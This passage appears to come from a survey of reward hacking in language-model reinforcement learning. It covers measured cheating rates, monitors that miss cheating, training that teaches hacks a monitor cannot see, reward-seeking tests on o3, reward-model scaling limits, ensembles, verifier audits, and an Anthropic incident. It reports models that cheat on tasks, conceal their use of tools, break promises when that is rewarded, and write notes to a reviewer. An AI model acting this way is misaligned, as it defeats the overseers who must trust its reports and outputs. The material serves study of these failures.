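Neither comparison can isolate the effect of compute, because developers don't disclose how much reinforcement learning each model received. The models also differ in their alignment training, which is meant to produce good behaviour rather than ability. Even a small amount of alignment training can have a large effect, as it did in OpenAI's experiment with trait rewards.

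AISI similarly concludes from its own results that the techniques used to train a model, including alignment training, substantially affect how much it cheats. If so, low rates for new models don't show that extra reinforcement learning is harmless. Suppose it adds 10 percentage points to a model's cheating rate and better alignment training removes 15. The rate falls by 5 points even though the extra compute raises it, and a developer that neglected the alignment training would see the full 10-point increase. For the same reason, the high rates of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are not evidence that more compute increases cheating.

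Gray Swan's results count against a simple version of the argument, in which developers cannot make models more capable without increasing visible cheating. Researchers could test the more careful version by training copies of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, while keeping the environments and alignment training the same.

### What a low rate can miss

A model has little to gain from an exploit when it can easily do the task honestly. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that alignment training suppresses reward hacking only while the model can still find honest solutions. This fits SpecBench, where the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests was largest for the largest programs. Gray Swan's low cheating rates on ordinary tasks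 may therefore not hold for tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

Thaman also reduced exploit rates by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, by making simple repairs to the environments. Rates can therefore fall this much without any change in the models.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on how cheating is defined. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess against a strong program as a test of "your ability". In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine available on the computer and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of the model's own ability as what it could work out for itself. In five further attempts, Astra never used the engine, and it lost. Five attempts are few, but chance cannot plausibly explain a change from 20 out of 20 to none. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably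 have read the original instruction as permission. On that reading, the first result shows a misunderstanding as much as a wish to cheat, although the misunderstanding does not excuse Astra's failure to mention the engine.

Clear instructions don't always prevent cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one, and the kind of cheating changed. Kouremetis notes that an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating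 in only 0.3% of logs from a well-known cybersecurity benchmark. The studies counted different things, but the roughly hundredfold difference between their results makes it risky to rely on any single audit.

All these rates also depend on someone noticing the cheating. AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run and treats its results as lower bounds, because this monitor may miss some cases. When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating.

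A test from Meta suggests how much cheating a monitor might miss. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes 169 records of AI agents doing research, with an average of 264 commands each. Human auditors had marked the commands that amounted to cheating, typically one per record. Claude Opus 5 was the best model at finding them, scoring 64.9 on a scale where 100 means flagging every cheating command and nothing else. A detector that missed 35% of the cheating commands and was wrong about 35% of the commands it flagged would score about the same. Monitors that only need to decide whether a run involved cheating may perform better, because that is easier than locating the exact command.

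Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the hacks a monitor detects during training can teach a model hacks that the monitor misses. A small calculation shows how this could affect published rates of cheating. Suppose that 90% of a model's attempts are honest and earn 0.5 points each, 9% involve cheating that the monitor catches and earn nothing, and 1% involve cheating that it misses and earn a full point each. The table shows what the ideal policy would do under a KL penalty of strength τ.

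| Optimisation pressure | Honest | Cheating, detected | Cheating, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Moderate (τ = 0.25) | 91% | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| Strong (τ = 0.125) | 62% | 0.1% | 38% |

Detected cheating falls at every step. Under moderate pressure, total cheating also falls slightly, from 10% to 8.7%, so even a careful audit at that point would show an improvement. Under strong pressure, more than a third of attempts involve cheating, but the monitor catches one in a thousand. This result assumes that undetected cheating earns more reward than honest work. If honest attempts also earned a full point, undetected cheating would stay at about 1% however hard the developer trained. Nothing in Gray Swan's results indicates that the models with low rates have learned to cheat undetected.

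Rates also don't measure how much harm each case does. AISI argues that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that several sources have seen exploits become more complex and take more steps. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which a percentage would count no more heavily than the deletion of a file.

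### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A cheating rate measures how often a model cheats given its current beliefs about its grader. One model may be honest because its developers want it to be, and another because it expects honesty to score well. Both will have the same cheating rate as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change.

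Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may have a narrow habit of skipping difficult software tests without considering how it is graded. A reward-seeker may also behave impeccably as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. In a plain example of reward-seeking, a late version of OpenAI's o3 returned 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and also given stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

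Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to measure this tendency. On tests designed to reveal it, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%, as Højmark and colleagues report. Nor is it enough to state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. The researchers therefore change the model's beliefs through training:

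1. They choose two behaviours that exclude each other. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a for-loop or with a more compact form called a list comprehension.

2. They generate documents in the style of academic papers, news articles and textbooks. These imply that the grader rewards comprehensions, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers for-loops. A matching set of documents implies the reverse.

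3. They train one copy of the model on each set.

4. They give both copies the same tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

5. They subtract one rate from the other. The result is the grader gap:

Grader gap = rate when the grader supposedly prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader supposedly prefers for-loops

Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's rules out some innocent explanations. If the documents simply remind the model that comprehensions exist, and it starts using them in 60% of programs, both copies should reach 60% and the gap is zero, because both sets of documents mention comprehensions. The conflict between authorities addresses another explanation, that the model infers users' preferences from the grader's. If one copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 40 points, and the model is following the grader over an authority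 with the opposite preference.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less after similar training, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to reward-hack less thoroughly.

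Siding with a grader about the style of a loop is harmless, but the 33-point gap in the unmodified model suggests that the tendency is not confined to experimental versions, because OpenAI had released that model for general use.

### From coding style to honesty

The same procedure produced the o3 results on keeping a promise to a supervisor. The gap there grew from 16 points in an early version to 78 in a late one. Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so chance cannot explain the increase. The gap also grew on another honesty test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

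When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the early version kept its promise 76% of the time and the late version 91%. A tester who saw only these cases would record an improvement. Yet the late version was far more willing to break its promise when it believed that doing so would be rewarded. The rate of dishonesty can therefore fall while reward-seeking grows.

It is unclear whether this explains the low rates of current models. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are finished products several generations newer. Højmark and colleagues argue that safety training might only teach a reward-seeker which behaviour earns reward in which situations, but they did not test this on o3. The honesty comparison covers only two points in the run, so it cannot show whether the change was steady or sudden.

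As a side effect, both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its usual level, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. The gap between the copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate on its own.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3 with the same method, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic graders. It may have received too little reinforcement learning to develop the tendency, it may have learned too little about how developers train models, or its graders may have left less to exploit. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce reward-seeking, and the result for o3 may not be typical.

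Anthropic's documents give some indirect support to the other side. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They also cite a report that Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its training environments were exploitable, and that this could affect its behaviour. They treat this as evidence only of awareness, since a model may know about its grader and still do what the user wants. Anthropic has also deliberately trained models in flawed environments. According to Faisal, it reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat there went on to misbehave more seriously.

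### Tracing a trait to the pressure behind it

The o3 experiment measured how much reward-seeking grew during training, but did not identify which part of training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that tests on several reinforcement learning set-ups supported the framework. They want developers to be able to find the pressure that favours a bad trait and remove it, instead of suppressing the behaviour after it appears.

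The simplest pressure of this kind is easy to work out for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a share p of the model's outputs have some trait, and these outputs earn on average Δ more reward than the rest. As the developer relaxes the penalty, p rises at a rate of

p × (1 − p) × Δ

for each unit increase in 1/τ. If 1% of outputs involve cheating and cheating earns 0.4 points more than honest work, the share grows by only about 0.4 percentage points per unit. Once half the outputs involve cheating, the same advantage adds 10 points per unit. A trait can therefore look stable for much of a training run and then spread quickly, even though the incentive never changed.

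Explaining why training rewards the trait is harder. The grader may reward cheating itself or something that often comes with it, such as finishing quickly. A monitor's penalty may reduce Δ for some kinds of cheating and leave it unchanged for others. A developer whose model scored 0.8% could measure these effects separately to check whether training had stopped rewarding cheating altogether, or only the kinds of cheating the monitor could detect.

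## Whether better rewards and limits on training can keep up

Improving the reward by collecting more human comparisons can roughly keep up with the optimisation pressure from best-of-n sampling, but it falls far behind reinforcement learning that runs without a limit. Developers can also reduce proxy failure, though not eliminate it, by restricting how far a policy moves, retraining the reward model as the policy changes, combining several reward models, or auditing their automatic graders.

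### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

The number of human comparisons limits what a reward model can know. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived this limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move K nats from its starting point, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

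The smaller of the two quantities sets the gain. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation adds nothing without more data.

The proof assumes a huge stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve. Each prompt makes a share p of them relevant, and the starting policy chooses among these without regard to their true reward. Two limits then apply:

- Divergence: a policy within K nats of the starting policy can raise the average true reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

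- Data: M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best strategy is therefore to pick the best relevant answer that appeared in a comparison. There are at most about 2pM of these, and the best of N draws from a bell curve averages no more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get close to these limits by using M comparisons to compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers. This reveals the group's full ranking, and when M is large, picking from the top of the ranking comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit.

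The usable divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 6 to 10 nats takes about 55 (e⁴) times as many comparisons and raises the maximum gain by 29%. If one answer in 100 is relevant to a typical prompt, 20,000 comparisons could support 6 nats and 1.1 million could support 10. These are the most favourable figures the theorem allows. With the ranking method used in the proof, going from 6 to 10 nats would take about 3,000 (e⁸) times as much data.

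Best-of-n also needs about 55 times as many answers to go from 6 to 10 nats, so a developer can keep up by increasing the data as fast as n. Keeping up with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty is much harder. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs, going from 6 to 10 nats takes only 29% more steps. Another 29% would take the policy to 16.7 nats and multiply the data required by nearly 800. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that affect neither reward, but it shows why collecting more comparisons in advance is not enough on its own.

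In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, or about 8 nats of optimisation pressure, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy achieved for any number of answers.

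For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the test barely separates the two. With realistic noise in the labels, log M fitted slightly better. The larger proxies favoured √log M more clearly, at least with noiseless labels. The choice of curve matters little for the main conclusion. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raised the peak. Another 1,000-fold increase would add 85% of that rise on the √log M curve and 111% on the log M curve.

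More seriously, Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers to approximate an ideal KL-penalised policy. They also fixed the comparisons in advance, whereas a developer can collect new ones on the policy's outputs as they change during training.

The theorem explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared gets an average score. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. But real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar answers very high scores, and the remaining remedies mostly try to stop a policy from exploiting this.

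### Limiting how far the policy moves

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which is meant to keep a policy within the range where its reward model is reliable, did not change the gold reward at any given divergence. They tested penalties of several strengths, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as if the run had been stopped early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at each divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

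A fixed penalty limits how much pressure extra training compute can put on the proxy reward, but it also limits how much the system can improve. A developer who wants further improvement from that compute has to relax the penalty, which is safe only with a better reward.

Another approach is to steer the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores accurately. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests gradient regularization, which favours flat regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely change the reward. The paper derives a link between flatness and the reward model's accuracy, and finds that the two go together in practice. The method did better than a KL penalty with human-preference rewards, with rule-based maths rewards and with a language model marking maths. The link also helps to explain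 the existing technique of resetting the policy from which the KL penalty measures distance. These resets led training to flatter regions, where the reward was more accurate.

This method makes better use of an existing reward model but adds no information about what people want. If the reward model makes an error in a flat region, the method does not steer the policy away from it.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

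New information can come from fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model for each one. A round covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

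R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting training over a distance d into k rounds, with retraining between them, adds βd log k to the gold reward from a single round. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round over a distance of 5.4 goes well past the peak in gold reward and gains 0.85. Two rounds over the same total distance gain 2.72, and four gain 4.59.

If this formula holds, rewards can keep up with reinforcement learning. Distance grew roughly in proportion to training steps in these experiments, so a developer who trains ten times as long needs about ten times as many rounds of the same length. That takes a lot of resources, but far fewer than multiplying the data by 55 for every few nats of distance.

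The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds can be added together. It also cannot hold for very short rounds, because the underlying formula overstates the gain close to the starting policy. Retraining does not reduce the part of the shortfall that α already reflects, such as random error in the scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence if the researchers restarted the policy from its original version each round.

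Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, partly because this gave it more data. But using only the latest 1,000 instructions also improved greatly on the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after four.

For their formula, Gao and colleagues assumed that each round would continue from where the last one stopped. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, however, the policy overoptimised early and never recovered. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a new reward model, because long optimisation had left too little variety in its answers. Restarting the policy each round avoided this but lost the distance it had moved in earlier rounds. The formula might still work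 if each round stopped before the gold reward started to fall, but these experiments ran every round for 6,000 steps.

Both studies also took their labels directly from a gold model, so they couldn't test Wang and colleagues' worry that policies and graders may adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. If human raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, their new comparisons will reinforce the mistake.

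### Combining several reward models

A policy may find it harder to exploit several reward models at once if they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. It tested two cautious ways of combining their scores, using either the lowest of the five or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

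With best-of-n, neither cautious method showed overoptimisation up to 12,500 answers, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. A plain average did overoptimise under those conditions. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a KL penalty, but a strength of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

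*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports more mixed results with human preference data. The researchers pretrained five reward models separately and fine-tuned each one five times. When an ensemble of separately pretrained models picked the best of several summaries, its pick beat the original policy's summary 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and averaged 85.3% for single models.

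But policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were in list format, compared with about 50% of the answers from a policy trained against the ensemble. In another task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the policy's summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on similar data extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a policy's outputs are very different from that data.

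Research since then has measured how much shared errors matter. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Standard ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between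 the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses what happens when best-of-n selection optimises against a panel of judges, which Kohli didn't test. If the judges' errors have thin tails, the winning score overstates true quality by at most √(2v log n), apart from any constant offset, where v reflects the spread of the judges' averaged error. In the paper's tests, four judges reduced v only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. That makes v a third lower than with a single judge, so a developer could go from 1,000 answers to about 32,000 with the same bound, compared with a trillion if the four judges were independent.

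The benefit is much smaller in reinforcement learning. The same kind of bound holds for a trained policy, with its KL divergence in place of log n. The four judges would therefore allow 1.5 times as much divergence, but without a KL penalty, a policy could reach that limit with 22% more training steps.

Disagreement between judges cannot reveal the errors they share. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were a point better, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. This is why the disagreement penalty that worked for Coste and colleagues does not protect against list formatting.

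*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a policy trained against an ensemble of reward models. If the models' errors cancel on average, the policy approaches the best possible one as the ensemble grows. Its shortfall is proportional to one over the square root of the ensemble's size, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches one that satisfies the biased preferences.

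*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school maths problems, using the average score from four judges as the reward. The model's accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average score kept rising. One of the judges was the model being trained, so the judges were not all independent, but the other three came from different model families and did not prevent the decline.

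### Auditing automatic checkers

Automatic checkers avoid some of the biases of reward models, but developers cannot find a checker's mistakes by studying its marks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a checker that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. Suppose a maths checker examines only final numbers. The answers it passes might all have valid working, or half of them might be lucky guesses. The checker gives the same marks in both cases, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. Any test based on those records would therefore flag a problem equally often in both cases.

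For the same reason, no correction based only on those records can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing correct ones. This applies to KL penalties too. Despite the theorem, a method such as gradient regularization can help when a checker's mistakes happen to follow the pattern the method relies on.

Audits can supply the missing information by checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct. The developer then uses the auditor's labels to adjust each training update. Moya and colleagues derive conditions under which this makes wrong answers rarer and correct ones more common. The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the checker's reward. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell as the checker's reward rose, and auditing only some of the answers reversed the decline. The method assumes that the auditor is always right, which is hardest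 to achieve on the difficult tasks where exploits are most likely to outnumber honest solutions.

### When environments arrive faster than reviewers can vet them

At a large developer, the number of graders is growing quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company's review of RL environments fell behind. Anthropic had built tools to review every environment automatically before and during training, and people then had to decide what to do about each one the tools flagged. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and exploitable or misconfigured tasks were appearing faster than staff could fix them.

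In February, during training, a model called Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the training environments that had caused them.

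In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system that runs the environments and the process for reviewing them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

Expanding reinforcement learning can lower the average quality of rewards, even if developers write new environments as carefully as before. Suppose 10% of new environments have a serious flaw, and reviewers can examine 1,000 environments a month and remove 90% of the flawed ones they see. Any environments beyond those 1,000 enter training without review.

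| New environments a month | Flawed environments removed | Flawed share of those that enter training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 90 of 300 | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 90 of 1,000 | 9.2% |

In this example, extra compute adds flawed graders indirectly, by creating demand for more environments than the reviewers can check. If the developer also trains for longer on each environment, the optimisation pressure on each grader rises too.

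The same episode shows that a developer can repair the damage. Going back to an earlier version of the model is particularly useful, because a model may retain an exploit after the reward improves. Beigi and colleagues' model returned to cheating much faster the second time its grader was flawed, and Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies did not recover under new reward models. Anthropic was able to avoid this problem in February because it noticed the behaviour within days and had a clean version to return to.

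Repair on this scale takes staff time more than compute. Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented more serious incidents. A model that it deliberately trained on flawed environments behaved much worse, which supports this view. But Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws remained after the freeze. Some flaws still escape detection, and human reviewers have dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Better detection tools will not help much if the reviewers are overloaded.

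In the calculation above, a developer could keep the flawed share at 1.1% by training only on reviewed environments. Reinforcement learning could then expand only as fast as the developer could review new ones.
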